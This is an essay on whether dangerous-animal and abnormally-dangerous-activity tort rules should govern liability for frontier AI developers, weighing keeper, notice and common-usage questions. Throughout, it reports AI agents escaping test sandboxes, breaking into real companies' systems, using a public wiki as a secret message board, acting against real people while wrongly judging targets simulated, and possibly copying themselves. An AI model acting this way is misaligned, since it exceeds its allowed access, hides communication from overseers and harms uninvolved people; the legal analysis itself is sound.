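# Limits of the dangerous-animal analogy for AI liability

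## What is the dangerous-animal rule, and why is it applied to AI?

The dangerous-animal rule is part of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. The keeper of a dangerous animal, meaning whoever owns or possesses it, must pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. English and American courts developed the rule for animals such as bears and tigers. In 2026, lawyers and campaigners argued for applying it, or a rule much like it, to the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their argument gained ground that year because AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

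### A tiger and a dog

Most tort claims are based on negligence, which makes people liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a man keeps a tiger behind a double fence and checks the locks every morning. One night a bolt snaps because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, and the tiger mauls a neighbour. The neighbour would lose a negligence claim because the keeper took reasonable care, but would win under strict liability, which applies whether or not the defendant was careless.

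Now suppose a neighbor's dog that has never growled at anybody bites a postman. The postman has to prove that the keeper was careless, perhaps because they left a gate open. If the dog bites someone else a month later, the keeper is strictly liable, because the keeper now knows the dog is dangerous. Lawyers call this the one-bite rule, though a history of lunging at strangers would also be enough. Strict liability depends on a known propensity, which means a dangerous tendency that the keeper knew about or had reason to know about.

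The standard American statement of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that courts are free to adopt or ignore. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reprints the relevant sections. Section 22 makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for the physical harm it causes, and defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury. Under Section 23, owners of other animals are strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and only if the harm comes from that tendency. According to *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009), about half of American jurisdictions had by 2009 made dog owners strictly liable by statute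 even without such knowledge.

Even for wild animals, strict liability covers only harm that results from what makes the animal dangerous. The previous Restatement gives the example of a tame bear that escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, where a careful driver runs into it. The bear's possessor is not liable to the driver unless the possessor was negligent, because sleeping in the road is not what makes bears dangerous. Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a set of jury instructions, has the same limit.

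England replaced its common-law rules with the *Animals Act 1971*. Under section 2(1), a keeper is strictly liable for damage done by any animal of a "dangerous species". Section 6 defines this as a species that is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or whose damage, however rare, is likely to be severe. For all other animals, section 2(2) requires a likelihood of damage, or of severe damage, arising from characteristics that are abnormal for the species, or normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper must actually have known of those characteristics. Deka Chambers (2021), a set of barristers, quotes one appeal judge who called the subsection "oracular and opaque" and another who called its drafting "grotesque". The Act is clearer about escapes, since a keeper whose animal gets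 away remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one.

Under Section 833 of the German Civil Code (BGB), whether an animal's keeper can avoid liability by showing reasonable care depends on what the animal is used for. A farmer can do so for a working dog, but the keeper of a pet cannot.

American law has a related rule for activities. Under section 20 of the Restatement, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the physical harm that results. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not one of common usage. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example, and many lawyers still use the older word "ultrahazardous". Lewis & Clark Law School teaches the test with the example of a farmer who burns off straw behind all the proper barriers,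 although about one such fire in ten still escapes. The risk is plain in that case, but it is harder to say whether burning straw counts as common usage.

### Why care is no defence

The Restatement (Second), published in 1977, justified the rule less well than later drafters did. As Simons shows, it mostly redescribed the rule and presented the description as a justification. It said that the keeper of a wild animal is liable because the animal is a danger not normal to the locality.

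One reason for the rule is that a wild animal remains dangerous even when its keeper is careful. Negligence law is poorly suited to this danger because courts ask whether the keeper locked the gate, but seldom whether anyone should have kept a tiger in that street at all. Strict liability leaves that decision to the keeper, who must count the likely injuries as a cost of having the animal. Economists of tort law emphasize this point. The Third Restatement gives it less weight and dismisses as oversimplified Judge Richard Posner's view that strict liability prompts owners to consider getting rid of their wild animals.

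The drafters gave more weight to fairness. A tiger's keeper chooses the animal for private reasons, and the neighbours get only the risk. Drivers endanger one another about equally, as do owners of ordinary dogs, but the tiger's neighbours impose no comparable risk on its keeper. Simons accepts most of this argument but finds weaknesses in it. A pet tiger may give its owner companionship just as a dog does, and everybody gains a little from blasting if it makes buildings cheaper. The drafters didn't say how widely an activity's benefits must spread before it no longer counts as endangering neighbours for private benefit. That question is awkward for AI because a great many people use it.

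The last reason for strict liability is that victims often cannot prove carelessness. An explosion, for example, may destroy the evidence that somebody packed too large a charge. American courts have often relied on this reason, but the drafters thought it weak because courts can already use the milder doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. Simons agrees with them. A problem of proof calls for making proof easier, but strict liability goes much further and excludes the defendant's evidence of due care altogether.

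The fairness argument also limits who can use the rule. Under section 24, a person who approaches the animal to get some benefit from it has no strict-liability claim. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and injures a neighbor, the neighbor recovers without proving fault, but a visitor injured by the tiger inside the zoo must prove negligence. Applied to AI, this distinction would help a company whose servers are attacked by a stray agent but would do little for a customer harmed by a chatbot's advice.

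### From tigers to frontier models

The comparison dates back to at least 2016, when Scherer suggested in *Digital Analogues (Intro)* that courts might treat especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and treat harmless systems or those with a proven safety record like domestic ones. Scherer's other four analogies were corporations, employees, children and prisoners.

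*Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, makes the firmer proposal that the law should treat developing frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Suppose a company runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, and somebody then gets round the model's safeguards and uses it to run an enormous internet scam. Under negligence law, the company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Courts would look at the release much as they look at a car accident, where they ask whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil would make developers pay for the harm even if they followed best practice, because nobody yet knows a practice good enough. Weil would also add punitive damages for dangers too large for ordinary damages to cover.

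By October 2026 the tiger had become a common illustration in arguments for holding AI companies strictly liable. That month, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, used the example of a tiger's owner to explain the proposed remedy to business readers. A few weeks later Solove (2026), in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, based a whole argument on the animal. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, had noticed news stories in which AI "escaped" and "acted on its own", and thought they directed attention to the wrong party. When a tiger escapes from a private park like those in the Netflix series *Tiger King* and mauls someone, nobody blames the tiger, and the keeper is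 strictly liable. Solove adds that owners are at least legally expected to keep tigers in cages, and that Congress went on to ban most private ownership of them, whereas companies hand AI to almost anyone. He also points out that Anthropic has told investors it may not be able to insure against the results. The piece is a polemic about whom to blame, and it does not test AI against the wording of section 22.

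Blame has to fall on someone. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), Seán Boddy and colleagues worry about AI agents whose principal, the person they act for, is hidden or does not exist. They add that AI agents are not the first non-human actors to operate in the world.

Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argues for strict liability without using the animal analogy. Porcaro wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) in late July, after an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into several other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Porcaro compares advanced AI with dynamite and nuclear waste, which stay hazardous even when everyone handles them properly. Developers themselves say that their models keep getting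 better at hacking and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect, and Porcaro thinks this comes close to meeting the legal test for strict liability. A strict rule would also spare judges and juries from having to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care. Porcaro suggests that liability might fall on the company hosting the model and its user together.

Porcaro concedes a serious difficulty in applying the doctrine, because courts have traditionally used it for bodily injury and property damage, whereas the OpenAI model, according to reports so far, took the answers to a test of hacking skill from its victims. Comparing the model to a tiger instead would not help, because sections 22 and 23 also cover only physical harm.

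The business-law professor Deven Desai also relies on section 20 in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). Desai goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English decision under which a person who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the natural consequences of its escape. A model that leaves its sandbox, the sealed-off part of a computer where developers test it, fits that description fairly well. Desai sees common usage as the obstacle. The suggested reply is that a rogue model most people cannot access is not in common usage, even if ordinary chatbots are.

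The choice of comparison matters because each has its own legal test. Solove relies on animals and Scherer drew on them, so both need AI to resemble one of the law's two classes of animal. Porcaro and Desai rely on blasting and similar activities, so they have to show that the activity is still uncommon and carries a high risk that care cannot remove. The objection that AI is nothing like a tiger does not affect their argument. Weil mentions both tigers and dynamite, but uses the tiger as an illustration and asks courts to apply the doctrine for abnormally dangerous activities.

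Other tort scholars resist any single rule. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" that wants the law to treat AI as it treats dynamite users and lion tamers, and objects to doing so for all AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the application and the type of harm. These are good objections to strict liability for every self-driving car and hiring tool, but they are weaker against proposals limited to a few companies and the gravest harms.

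### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale AI risk, published one such proposal as a full bill for American state legislatures to adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. A legislature that passed the bill would settle whether AI meets the two conditions of section 20, so courts would not have to decide.

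Strict liability under the bill begins only at catastrophic harm, which can take any of these forms:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset vital to the state's security, economy, health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over twelve months across a single developer's models. The infrastructure clause partly avoids Porcaro's difficulty, since a cyberattack can shut down a power grid without physically damaging anything. But a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would almost certainly fall short of every threshold.

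The bill would make frontier developers liable. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The figure is in square brackets, as is the name of the state, which suggests that legislators may change it. A frontier model is one that can work across at least two domains of human thought and is capable of causing catastrophic harm; single-purpose tools are excluded. The bill applies the computing threshold to the developer, not the model, so a company that has crossed it once would also be liable for a smaller model if that model is dangerous enough. Companies that share day-to-day management of AI development with a frontier developer are also covered, but passive investors and lenders are not.

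If several frontier developers worked on a model, for instance if one trained it and another substantially retrained it, they are jointly and severally liable. The victim can recover the whole loss from any one of them, and that developer can then claim contributions from the others according to each one's share in causing the loss. Putting Solove's point about the tiger in statutory form, the rule bars all of them from pleading that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or with an intention of its own.

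A separate clause deals with open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can copy, run and alter them. A frontier developer that releases one is strictly liable for catastrophic harm from any use of it, or of any model derived from it, for five years after release. The harm must be "reasonably foreseeable". The general rule has no such condition, so only developers covered by this clause can avoid liability by arguing that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable. This clause and the exemptions refer to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines but which presumably means a frontier model.

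The exemptions are broad, covering deployers, who build a model into a service, businesses that integrate or resell it, cloud and other infrastructure providers, suppliers of data and tools, accredited universities, and end users. An exempt party must be independent of the developers involved and stays liable under any other applicable law. Victims could sue alone or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no such cap where critical infrastructure is involved. Contracts could not force victims into arbitration or make a deployer cover the developer's liability.

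Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary for legislators, compares AI with blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, not with keeping tigers. It also revives the argument that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because decisions about design and safety stay inside a few laboratories. The Restatement's drafters found this argument weak, and their answer to it can be adapted to AI. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior points out that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can infer fault without seeing the underlying data. That inference is easy because every driver must obey a red light, but it is much harder where nobody has settled what a careful developer does, and there the institute's argument keeps some of its strength.

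At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Ohm also saw some use in existing law. State tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both support civil claims, and he praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations. Criminal law seemed less promising, because hacking offences can require proof of intent, a standard written for humans. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was preparing a bill based on recklessness.

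### What a court would apply today

Courts don't have to wait for Congress, but Weil calls negligence the only route to liability that is clearly available to plaintiffs now. Product liability, which holds makers responsible for defective goods, is a possible second route, but according to Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product.

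Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges applying today's law would probably not hold AI companies strictly liable, at least where they regard the technology as useful to society. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Calo still sees some hope in this approach, because negligence law has pushed companies towards better computer security and could do the same for AI.

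How much Calo's condition matters depends on which version of the Restatement a court follows. Under the 1977 version, an activity's value to the community weighed against calling it abnormally dangerous, so a developer could cite benefits such as medical research or cheaper software. The Third Restatement deliberately removed that factor. Under its section 20, a developer would do better to argue that AI is now in common usage, and the plaintiff would reply that hardly anyone trains a frontier model.

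## Is AI wild or domestic, and must its danger be known first?

A judge can call a tiger wild without knowing anything about the particular tiger. Tigers have stable traits and a long record, so their past behaviour is a good guide to what this one might do. The one-bite rule rests on a similar record for dogs, most of which are safe.

Frontier models have no comparable record. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the models underlying today's AI systems "polymathic", because they work in many unrelated fields, and "protean", because the same model can be a chatbot, a simple tool or an agent that carries out complex plans. A general-purpose model can write a wedding speech and look for flaws in a bank's software, while a narrow model that drives a car cannot also diagnose disease. A general-purpose model's behaviour also changes with each version,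 the tools a deployer connects to it and the user's instructions. It is also unclear what would count as the species. A court could choose AI in general, all frontier models, one company's models, or a single version with a particular set of tools, and the choice could decide the case.

### Wolves, Chihuahuas and software

In his 2016 essay, Scherer imagines a farmer whose pet wolf, Fang, escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens. The farmer must pay even if Fang had always been tame, but might owe nothing for a Chihuahua's first attack. Scherer (2018) used the comparison again in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, a law-review article on the legal status of autonomous systems.

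Scherer's suggestion that a proven safety record might make an AI system domestic is hard to reconcile with the wolf story. Fang's good record did not help the farmer, because the classification depends on how wolves in general behave. By the same logic, a safety record would count only if it covered a whole kind of AI system, and developers replace each kind with a new version before it has built up much of a record.

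Lior (2020) makes the fullest case against the comparison in *AI Entities as AI Agents*. Lior grants that AI systems, like animals, live alongside people, behave unpredictably and cannot fully communicate with them, and that people grow fond of both, but objects that nobody can sort AI systems into wild and domestic. Autonomous weapons are easy to call wild, but a system with an innocent purpose may be just as unpredictable. Domestic animals have been through domestication or are known to be obedient from birth, and AI has no equivalent sign. In one sense every AI system is domesticated, because programmers built it and trained it for a task. Lior concludes that the sorting is "arbitrary" because nobody can follow how the system reaches its decisions. The objection is stronger for general-purpose models, which have no single task for which anyone could have tamed them.

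Lior also points out that animals have needs and purposes of their own, whereas people make AI systems to serve human ends. This difference hardly helps developers. If a keeper is liable for harm caused by traits that nobody gave the tiger, a company that designed and trained its model has a weaker excuse. Lior favours strict liability, but would reach it by treating the AI system as an employee whose employer is liable for its wrongs. But as Ramakrishnan notes, an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and the tort is often negligence, so a court would have to decide what carelessness means for software.

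Lior also argues that classifying AI as wild or domestic adds nothing, because both classes end in strict liability. But a domestic animal's owner is generally strictly liable only after something like a first bite has shown the animal to be dangerous, and people worry most about the first injury a new model causes.

The wild class also fits badly with the kind of harm AI has recently done. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. According to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), one model reached a production database and another's malicious software ended up on 15 real systems. These intrusions are serious, but the American definition is based on bodily injury, so a model likely to steal data does not meet it. The English phrase "severe damage" could more easily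 cover such a model.

An advocate could reply that the same models belong in the wild class because they might help somebody make a weapon. Even then, the developer would not be strictly liable for a stolen database, because the limit that protects the keeper of the sleeping bear would apply here too.

### Is AI in common use?

The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities does not require classifying AI as wild or domestic, but it excludes activities in common usage. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, starts from the 1977 Restatement, where common usage is only one of six factors that a court weighs together. The others include the size of the risk, whether care can remove it, and whether the activity suits its location. Henson applies all six to a widely used tool for selecting patients for extra medical care, which favoured white patients over Black ones.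 On balance, Henson thinks the tool may qualify as abnormally dangerous. For AI, Henson would drop the common-usage and location factors.

Removing the common-usage factor would answer the objection. A legislature could remove it, and a court that follows the Second Restatement (1977) could give it little weight. A court that follows the Third Restatement has less freedom, because an activity in common usage fails that test outright. The factor also usefully keeps strict liability from applying to everyday risks. Anyone who removes it for AI would need another way to protect ordinary users and small businesses, whose use of a chatbot is no more unusual than driving.

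A better answer is to describe the activity more narrowly. Millions of people use AI, but Ramakrishnan describes a frontier dominated by a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If the activity is training frontier models, it is plainly uncommon. Developers could fairly reply that a town may have only one electricity company, but it would be odd to call electricity supply uncommon when the wires run to almost every house. Once a model has reached millions of customers, a court could see its developer the same way.

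Common use is a weak defence when a model escapes from a laboratory during testing. The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed all happened during cybersecurity evaluations, where the models ran without the safeguards used in released versions. Few organisations run such tests, and the public is not connected to them as it is to a power grid. The defence is much stronger when a released assistant causes harm.

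### Drawing the class by statute

A legislature can avoid much of this argument by writing its own definition, as Parliament did for dangerous species in 1971. The definition need not refer to bodily injury. Ramakrishnan cites a California law whose definition of catastrophic risk covers a frontier model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York has a similar law. These statutes require developers to adopt safety protocols and do not make them strictly liable, but a liability statute could use the same wording.

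The legislature still has to choose a boundary. The Future of Life Institute's model bill sets it at a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on that number in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He stated that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations.

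A company meets the bill's threshold if it has ever done a run that large, and Anthropic probably has. If the threshold applied to each model instead, most of the year's Claude models would have fallen outside the bill. A reply to backslashN in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having come from larger runs.

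Kaplan's statement does more to weaken the assumption behind the threshold, that only a company with enormous computing power can build a dangerous model. If 10²⁶ operations are no longer necessary, a new company could build a frontier model without crossing the threshold, and the bill would not cover it at all. backslashN draws a similar lesson for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power.

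Legislators could lower the figure, and the bill's separate capability test would still exclude harmless models. They could also drop the figure and rely on capability alone, but then a company might not know that the law covered it until experts had argued in court about what its model could do.

Another possible yardstick is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as one basis for limits on the pace of AI development. It reflects what a model has learned more closely than a count of operations does. But, as Kaplan explains, it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

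Legislators can therefore answer the objection that AI belongs to no natural class by defining AI in a statute, but somebody will have to keep that definition up to date, which has not been necessary for tigers.

### An agent with no record

The second objection is that developers often cannot know what a new model will do until it does it. This matters only if the law treats AI like a domestic animal, because a keeper's ignorance is irrelevant under the wild-animal rule.

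Suppose a company releases an agent that has never broken into anything. A customer asks it to collect freight prices. The agent breaks into a shipping firm's computers and shuts down the cooling in a warehouse, which spoils $2 million worth of food. The loss is physical, so the difficulty about stolen data doesn't arise, and for now we can treat the developer as the keeper.

If a statute has classed such agents as wild because they are prone to break into computers, the developer owes the $2 million even if testing found no problems. Under the one-bite rule, the shipping firm has to prove that the developer knew, or had reason to know, that the agent had an abnormal tendency to break into computers. If the tests, like the agent's record, were clean, the firm will probably fail to prove this and will have to sue for negligence.

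A negligence claim may be more useful to a victim than it sounds. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer cannot expect to escape liability by telling a jury that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour. Jurors might then ask why the company released the model at all, and could even award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. Developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan also proposes that when a model has behaved much as a criminal would, courts should send the case to the jury without further proof of carelessness. If courts accepted that proposal, someone harmed before the model was known to be dangerous would be much better off, although the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

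In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) suggests a new statute modelled on the Animals Act, with the user as the agent's keeper. The user would be strictly liable after losing control of an agent known to be dangerous, such as one without safeguards. But this raises the first-bite problem in English law, because an agent may never have behaved dangerously before. In that case, Krook concludes, the user would not know of the danger and would not be liable.

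This conclusion merges two separate rules in the Act. The keeper's knowledge matters only for animals that don't belong to a dangerous species. If the new statute listed a type of agent as dangerous, a user who knew nothing about it would still be liable. The gap Krook describes is real, but the drafters could close it by choosing the dangerous-species rule. Making the user the keeper also widens the gap, because users see far less of a model's past behaviour than its developer does.

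### Does one incident give notice for the next version?

Suppose the developer pays nothing for the warehouse incident, retrains the agent and releases version 2, which breaks into a hospital supplier. The developer will argue that version 2 is a different agent, while the supplier will argue that it is the same agent with more training. Animal law gives little guidance because retraining a dog doesn't make it a different dog, but "reason to know" is a broad phrase. If the developer built both versions by similar methods and had no good evidence that retraining had removed the tendency, a court should find that it had notice.

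A developer's own publications may show that it knew of a danger before anyone was injured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that the company had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. A victim's lawyer could argue that this is much like a keeper admitting that the dog had lunged at people before.

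The company would answer that the tests were artificial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. In each, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A model that attacks what it believes is a dummy target has not clearly shown that it would attack a real one.

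Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, weakens that answer. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that models under test in July took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the test, though they caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence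 even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. After October 2026, a developer that ignored such results would find it hard to claim that it had no reason to know of the danger.

The same researchers found similar results in models from other companies, which helps to show that the whole industry has notice. Companies also react to one another's accidents. Alspach reports that Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed an intrusion by its own models. But the finding creates a problem under the one-bite rule, which requires a tendency abnormal for the animal's category. If most frontier agents will sometimes break into computers, the tendency is normal for them and the rule does not apply. The English Act partly avoids this problem because it also covers traits that are normal only in particular circumstances, such as when an agent is pursuing a narrow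 task. In American law, the better response would be to admit that if ordinary frontier agents do this unless restrained, they are beginning to look like a wild category.

Notice also covers only the tendency the keeper knew about. A developer who knows that an agent breaks into computers has not been warned that it will give lethal medical advice. Developers can no longer plausibly claim not to know about the break-ins, but the one-bite rule would still excuse them from strict liability for the first harm of each new kind.

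### When it pays not to look

A rule that makes liability depend on what a company knew may also discourage companies from investigating the dangers of their products. Ramakrishnan argues that tort law already has this effect. A company that tests its product and records the dangers can cite the tests as proof of care, but it also gives the victim's lawyers evidence of what the product can do and what the company knew, which can support punitive damages. Regulators push drug and car makers to test anyway, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI.

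Ramakrishnan doubts that switching from negligence to strict liability would help much. Evidence of blame would still increase what a developer owes, through punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes proof of causation more useful to victims, and so riskier for developers to create. For example, a developer that keeps a model on its own servers may have logs showing that a criminal used it in an attack. If the developer publishes the model's weights instead, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh that advantage against the risk that a jury will find the release careless, a risk it doesn't face under strict liability.

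The one-bite rule differs from both because strict liability depends on knowledge of the danger. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that its new agent has a hidden tendency that would cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the tendency, and a repair would cost $20 million. Under the wild-animal rule, skipping the test costs the developer $10 million on average, while testing and repairing costs $3 million, so it tests. Under a one-bite rule that requires actual knowledge, as the English Act does, a developer that skips the test owes nothing in strict liability. Testing and repairing still costs $3 million on average, so the developer has a financial incentive not to test.

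Negligence law would reduce the reward for not testing if a jury thought a careful company would have run the test. The American "reason to know" standard would also reduce it if courts applied that standard to companies that chose not to look. Neither helps much when nobody has settled which tests a careful developer runs. What a company knows can also depend heavily on how it searches. One of Anthropic's four recorded incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August because a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant set. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Under an actual-knowledge rule, Anthropic would have had no notice from the January intrusion for seven months, and a company that never searched would never have had notice.

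Anthropic searched for dangers and published its findings anyway, and Ramakrishnan accepts that narrow self-interest does not explain everything these companies do. Still, a liability rule should not depend on their goodwill. A strict rule clearly does more to encourage the search for dangers than one that requires knowledge of them. But a strict rule does not make developers keep the logs that would prove what their models did. Ramakrishnan's main remedy looks more promising for that problem. It is regulation under which government bodies or neutral experts check that developers are investigating the risks.

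## Who is the keeper when developer, deployer and user all have a part?

A tiger's keeper is usually easy to identify. Under American law, it is whoever owns or possesses the animal. England's Animals Act 1971 uses the same test, but also counts the head of a household where a child under sixteen owns or possesses the animal. German courts ask who has the power to decide what happens to the animal and who keeps it for their own benefit. If an owner lends a tiger to a circus, both are keepers under the English Act, because one owns the animal and the other possesses it.

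An AI agent often has several possible keepers. The developer trains the model, a deployer may build it into a service, and a user gives it tasks. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, American law has few precedents for deciding which of them pays when an agent does damage. It is not even settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Weil warns that existing law may hold nobody responsible for an agent's conduct, even where a person who acted the same way would be a criminal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

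### From the laboratory to the open download

The keeper is easiest to identify when a developer runs a model inside its own company. Ramakrishnan says developers do this mainly to speed up AI research, and also to test and monitor other models. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a non-public Australian government Medicare portal.

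Under all three countries' rules, OpenAI was the keeper of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it had built them, was running them and stood to gain from the test. It was still their keeper during the nearly a week it took to realise what had happened. A developer does not lose possession of an agent that attacks a distant company while still running on the developer's computers. The delay would matter more in a negligence claim, as evidence of poor monitoring.

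The animal rule also fits this case better than product liability, which mainly covers goods a company supplies to others. Even so, a test can involve two organisations. When Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people in July, the UK AI Security Institute was running the test and Anthropic had built the model.

A paid service divides the keeper's role between developer and customer. In the earlier example, an agent collecting freight prices for a customer spoiled $2 million of food. Suppose it ran on the developer's servers. The developer could read its logs and switch it off, while the customer chose the task. Both benefited, since the developer earned a fee and the customer wanted the prices. The developer is the only keeper if possession decides the matter, but the customer may be one too if control and benefit also count. Krook likewise proposes making the user the keeper.

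Strict liability as a keeper would be harsh on a customer who cannot inspect or retrain the model. But customers do decide which jobs and passwords to give an agent, and negligence law can deal with careless choices.

A deployer that customises a model may take possession of it. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university receives a copy of a developer's newest model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks no court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless. Animal law leads to the same result, because a breeder who sells a tiger and hands it over is no longer its keeper.

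This weakens the case of campaigners who use the tiger analogy to argue that a developer should pay for whatever its model does. Comparing AI to blasting doesn't support their case either, because, as Ramakrishnan points out, courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use very dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them. The Third Restatement takes this view of guns, on the grounds that the danger lies in their improper use rather than in their sale.

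This problem is greatest with open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Under the Animals Act, the last keeper of an escaped animal stays liable only until somebody else owns or possesses it. Anyone who downloads a model possesses that copy at once, so the developer's liability for it would end with the download. A victim might argue that a developer who keeps the copyright still owns every copy, but a court would have to interpret ownership of an animal very broadly to agree.

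The last-keeper rule works better for a copy that nobody chose to take. Kahn mentions Anthropic's warning that small models might soon be able to copy themselves. If an agent copied itself onto a hospital's server, the developer would be its last keeper, and the hospital could say it had never taken the agent in. The Act also protects people who hold an animal only to stop it doing damage or to return it to its owner. By analogy, technicians who isolated the copy would not become its keepers.

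The owner of a stolen tiger still owns it and so remains a keeper alongside the thief. A developer whose model weights were stolen would be in much the same position. Animal law is therefore harder on a developer that loses a model to theft than on one that gives it away, although the published model may reach far more people.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill closes this gap with its five-year liability for open-weight releases. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. That would be a loss, since Ramakrishnan notes that published weights let outside researchers study a model's safety and may keep a few companies from controlling the technology. The rule might also do little to keep dangerous models off the internet. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that within a year and a half China would have open-source models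 as good at hacking as Anthropic's newest one. An American victim would struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer with no assets in the United States.

### When the victim is a customer

Under Section 24 of the Restatement, a visitor mauled inside a zoo cannot bring a strict-liability claim. The same rule would probably bar a strict-liability claim by a firm that hires an AI agent to tidy its accounts if the agent wrecks the firm's machinery. The firm could still sue for negligence or breach of contract.

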